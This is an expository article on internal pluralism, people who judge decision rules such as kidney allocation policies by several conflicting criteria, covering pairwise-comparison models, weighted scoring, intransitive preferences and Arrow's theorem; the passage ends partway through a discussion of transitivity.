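# Internal pluralism: people who judge a decision rule by several conflicting criteria, and what this means for aggregating preferences

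## One person, several criteria and a rule to be judged

A person has internal pluralism when they judge decision rules by several criteria, each of which has authority for them. When the criteria conflict, it is unclear which rule the person prefers overall, or whether they prefer one at all. Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si named the condition in a July 2026 paper about learning how people want automated decisions to work. The underlying problem is much older and belongs to value theory, decision theory and social choice theory (the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions). The problem matters in practice because researchers who design rules for sharing out kidneys or donated food often ask the public what they want, and must then combine the answers into one rule.

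A member of a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys judges each rule by three criteria. She wants it to do the most good, measured in years of life, to treat like cases alike, and to leave no group of patients without a kidney. Suppose two kidneys will arrive this year, one in spring and one in autumn. Each time, the hospital must choose between a 30-year-old who would gain 20 years from the transplant and a 70-year-old who would gain 8. The autumn patients are different people, but the two cases are alike in every respect she considers relevant. Since either patient could receive the kidney each time, there are four possible rules.

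| Who gets the spring kidney, then the autumn kidney | Years of life gained | Like cases treated alike? | Both age groups served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| younger, younger | 40 | yes | no |
| younger, older | 28 | no | yes |
| older, younger | 28 | no | yes |
| older, older | 16 | yes | no |

None of the four rules meets all her criteria. Two of the criteria are incompatible here, because a rule that decides both cases the same way gives both kidneys to one age group. Tossing a coin for each kidney helps only a little. It treats the two cases alike, but it yields an average of 28 years instead of 40, and half the time both kidneys still go to the same age group.

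Real policymakers face much the same problem. According to the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's glossary, they must balance utility (the most good for the most people) with justice (equitable access for all transplant candidates).

### Rules, criteria and orderings

A decision rule is a function that assigns an output to every possible case, such as a recipient to every available kidney. A criterion is one standard by which a person ranks decision rules; Flanigan and Si call it a priority. The last three columns of the table are criteria.

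A ranking is complete if, for any two options, it either places one above the other or ties them. It is transitive if, whenever it places x above y or ties them, and does the same with y and z, it also places x above z or ties them. A complete ordering is a ranking with both properties. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that better options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones. If there are finitely many options, every complete ordering has such a function. It has many, because only the order of the numbers matters, so 40, 28, 28, 16 describes the same ranking as 3, 2, 2, 1.

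Each of the committee member's three criteria orders all four rules, but she has no obvious way to combine the three orderings into one. In four of the six possible pairs of rules, each rule does better than the other on at least one criterion. In the fifth pair, the two mixed rules tie on every criterion. In the sixth, "younger, younger" does better than "older, older" on years of life and ties with it on the other two criteria.

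Laypeople do reason with several criteria when an interviewer gives them the committee member's job. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States and asked each to imagine helping a hospital committee design new rules for kidney allocation. The participants appealed to six values:

- how much the patient would gain
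- how urgent the need was
- how many other people would benefit
- whether the patient would look after the kidney
- whether the patient had behaved irresponsibly in the past
- fairness

Most participants combined several of these values and found a choice harder when the values conflicted. One participant, P9, appears under five of the six headings (all except future responsibility) and also objected to ranking patients by age, because P9 thought everyone should be "treated and kept alive". Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common such people are, and the researchers chose patient features that would produce real trade-offs. Still, a method for learning what people want has to handle answers like P9's.

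### Asking in pairs

Nobody can rank whole rules directly once there are more than a handful. With 20 kidneys and two candidates for each, there are 1,048,576 possible rules. Researchers therefore tend to use pairwise comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two options. In some studies, the options are two whole policies. More often the comparison is local, meaning that the options are two outputs in a single case, such as giving a kidney to one patient or to another.

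Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) ran a typical study of this kind in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They described patients by three attributes with two values each: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each of 289 online respondents saw all 28 pairs and had to choose one patient from each to receive the kidney.

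To turn such choices into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each option *i* a positive score $p_i$ and sets the probability that *i* wins against *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Their worked example has three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, and 100 answers for each pair. Suppose that *a* beats *b* 63 times, *a* beats *c* 72 times and *b* beats *c* 58 times. If *a* has a score of 1.00, the best-fitting scores for *b* and *c* are 0.57 and 0.40. The model then predicts that *a* beats *b* with probability 1.00/(1.00 + 0.57), or about 0.64. For the other two pairs it predicts 0.71 and 0.59. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers with which to fit three observed shares, and its predictions are close to the data but not exact.

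If we set $s_i = \ln p_i$, the same formula becomes $1/(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$. This makes Bradley-Terry a random-utility model in which each option has one score, and the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option depends only on the gap between the two scores and grows with it. Developers of language models fit the same formula to people's choices between two replies.

In the kidney survey, the most popular profile (young, light drinker, otherwise healthy) scored 1, and the runner-up, which differed only in the skin cancer, scored 0.236. The gap reflects how rarely anyone rejected the first profile. As Freedman and colleagues point out, it does not mean that saving the first patient is over four times as important as saving the second. They used the scores only to break ties between ways of matching donors and patients that produced the maximum number of transplants. Even so, in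 their simulations patients with the top profile got a kidney match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

### From many people to one ranking

Preference aggregation turns several people's preferences into a single collective ranking or choice. In the standard framework, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each individual *i* has a preference ordering $R_i$ over a set of alternatives. An aggregation rule is a function that takes one ordering per person and returns a social preference relation $R$. Under pairwise majority voting, for instance, *x* ranks at least as high as *y* if at least as many people prefer *x* to *y* as prefer *y* to *x*.

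For internal pluralism, the important assumption is that each person starts with a single finished ranking, since every $R_i$ is complete and transitive by definition. The group relation $R$ need not be either. Kenneth Arrow imposed completeness and transitivity on $R$ as extra conditions in his impossibility theorem, and other theorists have relaxed them. The framework therefore allows for a group that cannot rank two policies, but not for a member who starts out unable to rank them. The committee member, who holds three orderings, would have to submit just one.

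Freedman and colleagues skipped the individual orderings and fitted one set of scores to all 8,092 answers at once. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) identifies this pooling as the step that merges all respondents' preferences. Pooling is convenient, but it hides how sure each respondent was. In the worked example, the fitted scores would be the same whether the 63 votes for *a* over *b* came from 63 people with no doubts, against 37 equally sure opponents, or from 100 people who all found the choice agonising and happened to split 63 to 37.

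### What internal pluralism is easily confused with

Internal pluralism is most likely to be confused with disagreement between people, because both appear as a split vote in a survey. Keswani and colleagues gave all 20 of their interview participants the same two comparisons, and patient A won by 14 to 6 in one and by 12 to 8 in the other. Those counts could have come from people who each applied a single criterion but differed over which one, or from people who were each torn between several. Resolving disagreement between people requires a fair way to trade one person's view against another's, while resolving a conflict within one person requires learning how that person wants to make the trade-off, if they have a view on it at all.

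The committee member's conflict differs from uncertainty about which moral theory is true. Someone with that uncertainty might give a 60 percent chance to utilitarianism, on which only total welfare counts, and 40 percent to a rival theory of equal rights. She believes that at most one of them is correct, so a good enough argument for one would let her discard the other. The committee member is sure that years of life, equal treatment and inclusion all count, and a better argument for one of them would not discredit the rest.

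Uncertainty about facts is different. Six of the 20 interviewees voiced uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, plural values are not needed to explain conflicts that come from ignorance. A medical file could end this kind of hesitation, but not the committee member's, because she already knows everything about her two kidneys.

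Indifference means that no criterion gives much reason to prefer either option. Most people would be indifferent between two patients who differ only in their initials. In an example from Keswani and colleagues, one patient has three dependents and one year on the waiting list, while the other has no dependents and seven years on the list. A person who cares about both features has strong reasons on each side. This is conflict, in which strong criteria favour opposite options and neither side clearly prevails. Flanigan and Si's formal model separates conflict from indifference by tallying the reasons for each option separately. In a forced comparison, though, either state can end in something like a coin toss.

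Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the conversation. A person who changes their mind can hold one complete ordering on Monday and another on Tuesday without being divided on either day, whereas the committee member is pulled by all three criteria at once. The two are hard to tell apart from answers alone. Keswani and colleagues took their two shared comparisons from an earlier experiment in which many participants reversed their choice when asked the same question again, and these reversals were associated with how difficult people found the question. Some of those participants may have changed their view, while others may have been divided all along and settled on a different side the second time.

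### Plural values and plural judgements

In moral philosophy, "pluralism" usually means a claim about value itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes foundational pluralism, on which no one value includes all the others, from the milder view that the many values people choose between all contribute to a single more basic one. W. D. Ross was a foundational pluralist about duty, because he thought there are several basic duties with nothing in common. A hedonist who values friendship and knowledge only as sources of pleasure is a monist. Ross and the hedonist disagree about what value is like, and finding out how a given person compares two patients would not be enough to settle that disagreement.

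Internal pluralism, by contrast, is a fact about a judge, and either it or value pluralism can hold without the other. Even if Ross is right about duty, a person who ranks every allocation rule by years of life alone is not an internal pluralist. And even if hedonism is true, the committee member is an internal pluralist because she judges by three criteria, though she may be mistaken to do so.

A monist can even recommend deciding by several values. People who constantly aim at the best consequences may fail to bring them about because they aim at them, so a monist can advise them to use whatever way of deciding works best, including one that treats several values as distinct. Someone who follows this advice is a borderline case. She uses several criteria, but only because they serve the one value she believes in, and she would drop any that she learned no longer did. An interviewer who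 saw only her choices between patients might not be able to tell her from the committee member.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites 2008 work by Gill and Nichols as confirmation that people experience ethical values as plural and apparently irreducible. This directly supports internal pluralism, but it supports value pluralism only if moral experience is a good guide to what value is like, which a monist can deny.

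The psychologist Philip Tetlock described something close to internal pluralism in 1986, though the term itself may be recent. In his value pluralism model of political reasoning, people reason from several core values and find a decision hard when those values conflict. Flanigan and Si turned this idea into a mathematical model in which each criterion gives a ranking of whole decision rules.

This leaves open what the committee member prefers overall. On one view, she weights each criterion and adds up the results, which gives her a complete ordering that a single utility function can represent. On another, her criteria are like voters who each submit a ranking, and combining them runs into the same obstacles as combining the rankings of a group, including Arrow's theorem. On a third, some of her conflicts stay unresolved, so for some pairs of rules she neither prefers one to the other nor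 regards them as equally good.

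## The view that a person weighs the criteria into one ranking

The committee member cannot say offhand which of the four kidney rules is best, but she may still have a ranking that she has not worked out. People often trade off goods that share no common unit, as when a family choosing a flat gives up some space for a shorter commute. On the weighing view, the committee member can do the same with years of life, equal treatment and inclusion, and if she hesitates between two rules, it is because their weighted totals are close.

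A person can rank options without first assigning numbers to them. *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* (Thoma, 2019) examines the philosopher Richard Bradley's account, on which a preference is a judgement, all things considered, that one option is more desirable than another. Bradley points out that people can often make such judgements without being able to put a precise figure on either option. If someone's judgements are complete and consistent, a theorist can supply the numbers afterwards.

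### Scores and weights

Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Decisions with multiple objectives*, a book first published in 1976, set out the standard way to find those numbers. A library catalogue describes it as a method by which a "confused decision maker" can "systematically probe his true feelings", which presupposes that the feelings are there to be found. The usual model adds up a weighted score for each criterion:

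$$v(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, v_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is how well a rule does on criterion *i*, and $v_i$ turns that into a score from 0 (the worst level) to 1 (the best). The weights $\lambda_i$ sum to 1.

The four kidney rules yield between 16 and 40 years of life. If every extra year counts equally, 16 years scores 0, 28 years scores 0.5 and 40 years scores 1. The other two criteria score 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table compares two of the rules under two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the criteria.

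| Rule | Years of life | Like cases treated alike | Both age groups served | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| younger, younger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| younger, older | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Moving 0.2 of the weight from years of life to inclusion reverses the ranking. Moving half that amount gives weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and both rules then total 0.60.

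A criterion's weight measures the value of going from its worst level to its best, so it depends on how far apart those levels are. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, noted that a planning committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consultancies, had set weights without explicitly considering these ranges. In 1972 the committee split the firm's overall aim into twelve measures, with weights such as 0.12 for retained earnings and 0.15 for the scope of services. To find where the firm fell furthest short, it multiplied each weight by the gap between the present score and the desired one. The committee and the board thought this a big improvement on informally stated aims.

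In the kidney example, suppose the best available rule yielded 28 years of life instead of 40. The range would shrink from 24 years to 12, so the weight on years of life should halve relative to the other two criteria. Someone who says years of life are "half of what matters", whatever the range, has not said how much of the other criteria she would give up for one more year.

Adding the scores also requires mutual preferential independence, which means that how a person trades off any group of criteria does not depend on the levels of the others. The committee member could easily violate this condition. If both age groups will get a kidney whatever she decides, she might prefer 28 years of life with like cases treated alike to 40 years without. If one group will get nothing either way, equal treatment might mean little to her, and she might prefer the 40 years. No weights can produce both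 preferences, because inclusion adds the same amount to both options in each comparison and cancels out. Some of these combinations are not offered by any rule in the table, but the condition covers them too.

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state that with three or more criteria, an additive function exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. The "if" half relies on technical assumptions, including that a criterion's level can vary smoothly, so for yes-or-no criteria independence is necessary but may not be enough. At Woodward-Clyde, independence seemed a reasonable assumption in most cases. One exception involved the firm's ability to attract shareholder investment, a measure the committee dropped because other measures already covered it.

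Even when independence holds, careless questions can produce the wrong scores. In an example from Smith and Dyer, a person values a life by multiplying its quality *q* by the square root of its length *l*, with consumption held fixed. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\ln q + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln l$, so an additive model can match her ranking exactly. But if an analyst asks her which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6, while the correct midpoint for the additive model is 0.447, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who used 0.6 might rank lives in an order that she would reject. So a person who disagrees with her computed total may have a sound ranking that was scored incorrectly.

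The totals can also explain why her answers vary. Suppose we multiply them by 10, a factor that sets how noisy her answers are, and use the results as the scores $s_i$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. With the first set of weights, the gap between the scores is 1.5 and she chooses "younger, younger" about 82 percent of the time. With the weights that produce a tie, she chooses it half the time. Each answer is then a noisy reading of one underlying ranking, which an analyst can recover by asking enough questions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that random-utility models like this one are a special case of their own model, which keeps the criteria separate.

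### Do people weigh consistently?

If people weigh moral criteria into one ranking, the trade-offs they make in different situations should be consistent with each other. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested this with a dilemma about a war that country A is certain to win. In one version, conventional fighting would kill 6 million soldiers and almost no civilians. Bombing that killed 4 million civilians would end the war immediately and save almost all the soldiers. Country A could also choose an option in between, saving about 1.5 soldiers for every civilian it killed. The researchers asked people which option they felt was morally right.

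The 1,745 participants were US adults recruited online in 2016. Each participant twice answered 21 scenarios with different numbers. In the baseline condition, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, and the other fifteen also offered compromises. 71 percent of participants chose a compromise at least once.

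Guzmán and colleagues measured consistency with the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if a person's choices imply that *x* is at least as right as *y*, her other choices must not imply that *y* is more right than *x*. Someone answering all 21 scenarios could violate the axiom up to 152 times. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. Simulated participants who responded to the numbers as the real participants did on average, but had no ranking of their own, had a median of 45. Among the real participants who compromised in the baseline condition, 59 percent had no violations and 92 percent had seven or fewer.

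The researchers also fitted a function to the average answers. With its exponents rounded, it is

$$v(c, s) = \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1 - \alpha) s}$$

where *c* and *s* are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive and $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. This is an additive model with two criteria. Because of the square roots, each additional million lives saved in one group counts for less than the last, so the best option can be a compromise. If every life in a group counted equally, the best option would be one of the extremes, except when there was a tie.

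In the baseline condition, $\alpha$ was 0.61, so for the version of the war described above, the function is highest when about 2.0 million civilians and 2.9 million soldiers survive. When the soldiers had volunteered, $\alpha$ rose to 0.80, which raises the best number of surviving civilians to about 2.9 million. When the civilians had supported the war, $\alpha$ fell to 0.49, which lowers it to about 1.6 million. People apparently weighted civilians and soldiers differently depending on who had consented to the war, which is compatible with having one ranking for each situation.

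These results count against the idea that moral criteria cannot be weighed at all. The psychologist Joshua Greene had proposed that the thought of killing innocent people sets off an emotional alarm that nothing can outweigh. In response to the study, he said his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory still cannot explain why people's compromises were so consistent with each other.

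The study's implications for the committee member are less clear. Both of its criteria counted lives, and the scenarios stated how many soldiers each civilian death would save, whereas nobody can tell her how many years of life are worth giving up for equal treatment. Guzmán and colleagues also don't describe any way for participants to answer that they had no verdict. A participant without one could have followed a simple policy, such as never bombing civilians, and looked perfectly consistent. In both conditions, 367 participants chose the same extreme every time. Many of them may have had firm convictions, but choices based on a convenient policy would also satisfy the axiom.

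There is also evidence that people's weights depend on how a researcher asks. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked a total of 500 participants in three studies to judge pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. People gave more priority to effectiveness in matching tasks, where they adjust one option until it is as good as the other, than when they chose between the treatments or rated them, even when the same people did the different tasks. Unlike a change in who consented to a war, a change in the format of a question is not a moral reason to change the weights. If the committee member's weights shifted in this way, an analyst would have to decide which format revealed her real ranking.

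### Lopsided comparisons

Philosophers also defend an overall standard with the argument from notable-nominal comparisons, which doesn't rely on survey evidence. It is an argument against normative pluralism, the view that there are things we ought to do by standards such as morality and self-interest, but no fact about what we ought to do overall when those standards conflict. Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, illustrates the argument with Peter Singer's example of a drowning child whom you can rescue only by getting your clothes wet. Morally, you ought to rescue the child, and as a matter of self-interest, you ought to stay dry. Most of us want to add that you ought to rescue the child overall, because the moral gain is enormous and the personal loss is trivial. But to say that the gain outweighs the loss, we seem to need a standard that covers both.

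The same reasoning applies to criteria for allocating kidneys. Suppose a rule would add thousands of years of life but make one patient wait a day longer than an otherwise identical patient. The committee member would probably accept it at once. If nothing connected her criteria, she should find this case as hard as the choice between the two rules in the table.

Mathias Sagdahl defends pluralism against the argument. He argues that when we say you ought, all things considered, to rescue the child, we may mean only that every relevant standpoint recommends it. Self-interest usually does too, because a policy of committing moral atrocities for trivial rewards rarely benefits the person who follows it. Our intuitions may not adjust if a philosopher stipulates that letting this child drown would have no bad consequences for you, because such a case is unrealistic.

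Because of this reply, Case doubts that the lopsided argument is decisive, but he sees two problems with the reply. The first is that the more standpoints there are, the less likely they are to agree. The second is that the lopsided argument still has force when both stakes are large but one is much larger. Sagdahl considers a person who must either pay $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die, and suggests that either choice may be rationally acceptable. Case asks what happens if the price is only $3,000. The first problem is serious in the kidney case. Equal treatment still counts against the rule with the one-day delay, however many years of life that rule adds, so the committee member's verdict cannot come from agreement among her criteria.

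Case's own argument uses Gyges, the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges can remain a shepherd, which is moral but bad for him, or use the ring to seize the throne, which is good for him but wicked. Case adds a third option: Gyges could become king by winning a legitimate magic contest. This is as good for him as seizing the throne and as moral as remaining a shepherd, so it seems clear that he ought to do it. But the contest is not the single best option by morality alone or by self-interest alone, so Case concludes that the "ought" must come from a standard above morality and self-interest.

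But Gyges does not need weights to reach this verdict, because the contest is at least as good as each alternative on both standards and better on one. The committee member can prefer "younger, younger" to "older, older" for the same reason, without deciding how much a year of life is worth. Lopsided cases require only very rough weighing. Under both sets of weights in the table, 24 extra years of life outweigh equal treatment, yet the two sets give opposite rankings of the two rules.

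We can also rank two things without being able to measure the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of a square's diagonal, which is plainly longer than its side, although nobody can say exactly how much longer without irrational numbers. Case accepts that our reasons may have what Susan Wolf called "pockets of indeterminacy". If his arguments succeed, they show that some conflicts between standards have an overall answer, which is much less than a complete ordering.

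### A total without a verdict

The additive model does not allow such pockets. Once an analyst has the scores and weights, every rule has a total, so any two rules are either ranked or tied. But the model does not supply the weights, and Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) warned in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* that there is "no magic formula" for making trade-offs between values. If the committee member cannot say how many years of life she would give up for inclusion, an analyst can still calculate a total by choosing a weight for her, or by inferring one from answers she felt forced to give.

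In an example from Flanigan and Si, a person must choose whether a runaway trolley spares her mother or 1,000 other people. If she wants both to protect her family and to save as many people as possible, she may have no answer that she would stand behind. If she had to answer repeatedly and split her choices evenly, a random-utility model would give both outcomes the same score. It would do the same if she split her choices evenly between sparing an old sandwich and a plastic bag, which is their example of indifference.

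A defender of the weighing view can reply that the person has a ranking but has not found it yet. Thoma's account of preference allows for this. On her account, a preference tracks what is more desirable in light of all the person's relevant attitudes, even if the person has not yet made that judgement. Ideal deliberation could lead the person to it. This is plausible for someone who has not thought about the question for long. But it helps with the trolley only if deliberation would eventually favour one side or show that the two are equally good. The theorem about additive functions cannot establish that, because it assumes a complete ordering. On Bradley's account, no precise numerical model represents incomplete preferences. Forced answers cannot settle the matter either, because a person with no verdict can give the same answers as a person with a near tie.

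## The view that criteria act like voters inside one person

Even if the committee member cannot say how much each criterion matters, she can count how many favour each rule. On the voting view, each criterion ranks the options as a voter would, and the person needs an inner rule, like a voting method, to combine the rankings into one verdict.

The simplest inner rule is to go with most of the criteria. In the kidney example, "younger, younger" beats each mixed rule by two criteria to one, because it does better on years of life and on equal treatment. "Older, older" loses to each mixed rule by two to one, and also loses to "younger, younger". She gets a complete ordering without weighting the criteria, and the mixed rules tie in the middle. But however much she cares about serving both age groups, that criterion has only one vote and loses to the other two.

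### How three rankings make a cycle

With other rankings, the same method produces no ordering. Suppose the manager of a food charity is comparing three rules for sharing out donations. Rule 1 sends each donation to the nearest food bank, rule 2 gives every food bank a turn, and rule 3 sends each donation to the poorest district that month. He ranks them by three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
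|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | rule 1 | rule 2 | rule 3 |
| Equality | rule 2 | rule 3 | rule 1 |
| Need | rule 3 | rule 1 | rule 2 |

If he follows the majority of his criteria, he prefers rule 1 to rule 2 (on efficiency and need), rule 2 to rule 3 (on efficiency and equality) and rule 3 to rule 1 (on equality and need). Each criterion gives a transitive ranking, but his three preferences form a cycle. No utility function fits them, because it would have to assign rule 1 a higher number than rule 2, rule 2 a higher number than rule 3, and rule 3 a higher number than rule 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the same pattern for three voters and traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

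If an analyst looked for the manager's favourite rule by knockout, the result would depend on the order of the questions. The manager prefers rule 1 to rule 2, rule 2 to rule 3, and rule 3 to rule 1, so whichever rule sits out the first round wins. For example, if rules 1 and 2 are compared first, rule 1 wins and then loses to rule 3. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three rules the same score, because each has one win and one loss. It would therefore predict an even chance for every answer, even if the manager would give the same three answers every time.

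McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, showed that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cycles, given suitable voters. A real test of whether criteria act like voters therefore has to fix the criteria in advance, because an analyst who could invent them after seeing someone's answers could always claim that each answer matched what most of the criteria favored.

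### Do people choose in cycles?

The mathematician Kenneth May ran such a test. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that circular preferences are to be expected when people judge by many criteria. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes May's experiment, in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z for intelligence; y, z, x for beauty; and z, x, y for wealth. These rankings had the same structure as the food charity's. The students saw the partners in pairs, at different times, and could not call a pair equal.

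Of the 62 students, 17 (27 percent) chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Always choosing the option that is better on two of the three criteria would produce this cycle. If all 62 had answered at random, about 8 would have given these answers. The 45 students who did not cycle gave answers that fit a ranking, so at least 73 percent of the students did not always follow the two-out-of-three rule.

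The sociologist Arnold Rose doubted that such cycles reflect stable preferences. In a study published in 1957, 74 students judged which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and did so again two months later. Moscati reports that Rose counted 341 cycles in the first round and 336 in the second, but more than 90 percent of the first set did not recur. Those that did recur involved crimes that the students had ranked close together. Rose attributed the cycles to carelessness and to random choices between crimes that the students considered equally serious. His study is a limited test of May's explanation because he did not describe the crimes by conflicting criteria.

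In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles that did recur, using a different inner rule. A person following this rule chooses by the more important criterion unless the options are close on it, in which case they choose by the other. Suppose a doctor gives a kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, but considers differences of three years or less too small to trust. When the difference is that small, the doctor chooses whoever has waited longer. Patient A would gain 10 years and has waited 6, patient B would gain 13 and has waited 4, and patient C would gain 16 and has waited 2. The doctor chooses A over B and B over C because of their longer waits, but chooses C over A because C would gain six more years. This cycle needs only two criteria, whereas majority rule produces a tie when two criteria disagree.

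Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He expected some people to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each then chose between every pair 20 times. One participant chose the larger prize 75 to 85 percent of the time between neighbours, but only 15 percent of the time between the two extremes.

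Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half the time. By that standard, he found statistically significant violations of transitivity in five of the eight participants. When he explained transitivity to them, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected that this standard can indicate a cycle where there is none. They imagine an academic who meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she taught that day. On Mondays the order by distance is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni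 centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her ranking is transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when the days are combined, just as Condorcet's cycle appears when voters' rankings are combined.

They proposed a test that allows a person's ranking to vary but requires it to be transitive at each moment. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, every three options must satisfy

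$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

To see why, suppose someone prefers *x* to *y* 90 percent of the time and *y* to *z* 90 percent of the time. She must hold both preferences at once at least 80 percent of the time, and whenever she does, she also prefers *x* to *z*. If she chooses *x* over *z* only 70 percent of the time, the left side is 1.1 and varying rankings cannot explain her answers. The academic's choices add up to exactly 1, so she passes.

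Six of Tversky's eight participants broke this condition at least once, but only one did so by more than sampling error could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also ran their own version with 18 unscreened students and three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the condition significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce, and both came from the same student. The test could detect violations, since in simulations it rejected about 77 percent of choice patterns drawn at random from outside the model.

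The same idea could explain May's result. Suppose each student answered each question by a single criterion, picked at random. Two of the three criteria favour x over y, two favour y over z and two favour z over x, so the chance that a student gives all three of these answers is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. About 18 of the 62 students would then do so, and May found 17. This does not show that the students chose this way, but asking each question only once cannot rule it out.

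Some later evidence favours real cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries over which preferences might cycle. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on varying but transitive preferences. But money lotteries differ greatly from rules for sharing kidneys, and there is little evidence that people hold stable cycles over moral questions.

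The dispute also matters less for internal pluralism than for utility theory, because a student who counted every criterion as a vote on each question and a student who used a different criterion for each question would both have judged by several criteria. The two students can also give identical answers to pairwise questions.

### Arrow's theorem

The food charity's manager might hope to avoid cycles by finding a better inner rule than majority voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings meets five modest conditions when there are at least three options. With criteria in place of voters, the conditions are:

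- **Unrestricted domain:** the inner rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering:** the result is always complete and transitive.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion ranks *x* above *y*, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the result ranks *x* against *y* depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no criterion always gets its way whenever it ranks one option above another.

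The food charity's table shows why the conditions clash. An inner rule that produces an ordering cannot agree with the majority of criteria on all three pairs, so on at least one pair it must not rank the majority's choice strictly higher. Suppose that pair is rules 1 and 3, where only efficiency favours rule 1, and the inner rule ranks rule 1 at least as high as rule 3. By independence, the inner rule must do the same whenever efficiency alone favours rule 1 over rule 3.

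Now suppose instead that efficiency ranks the rules 1, 3, 2, while equality and need both put rule 3 first and may rank the other two in either order. Rule 1 is still at least as good as rule 3, and rule 3 is better than rule 2 because it ranks higher on every criterion. By transitivity, rule 1 is better than rule 2. Since this holds however equality and need rank rules 1 and 2, independence implies that efficiency alone can put rule 1 above rule 2. Repeating the step for the other pairs shows that efficiency is a dictator. If the majority had failed on a different pair, the dictator would have been equality or need.

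### Which conditions hold inside one head?

**Ordering.** The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting groups to be rational in the way that individuals are. That criticism does not apply here, because the verdict belongs to an individual. There is also a standard argument that a person with cyclic preferences can lose money for nothing. If the manager has rule 3, he should be willing to pay a little to switch to rule 2, a little more to switch to rule 1, and more again to switch back to rule 3.

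Many people consider transitivity too obvious to need an argument. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, asks where that impression comes from. The philosopher Larry Temkin attributes it to our assumption that an option's value depends only on its own features, not on what we compare it with. If each option has a fixed score, and better options have higher scores, "better than" seems bound to be transitive.

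Muñoz replies that this follows only if the score is a single number. In his example, three people have different tastes in snacks.

| Snack | Value for Alan | Value for Betty | Value for Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Bananas | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cherries | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The value of apples is the whole row (10, 0, 1), which stays the same whatever apples are compared with. Adding up each row ranks apples first with 11, then bananas with 7 and cherries with 3. But if one option is better than another when it is better for most people, apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries and cherries beat apples. So fixed values guarantee transitivity only if we also rule out certain ways of combining them.

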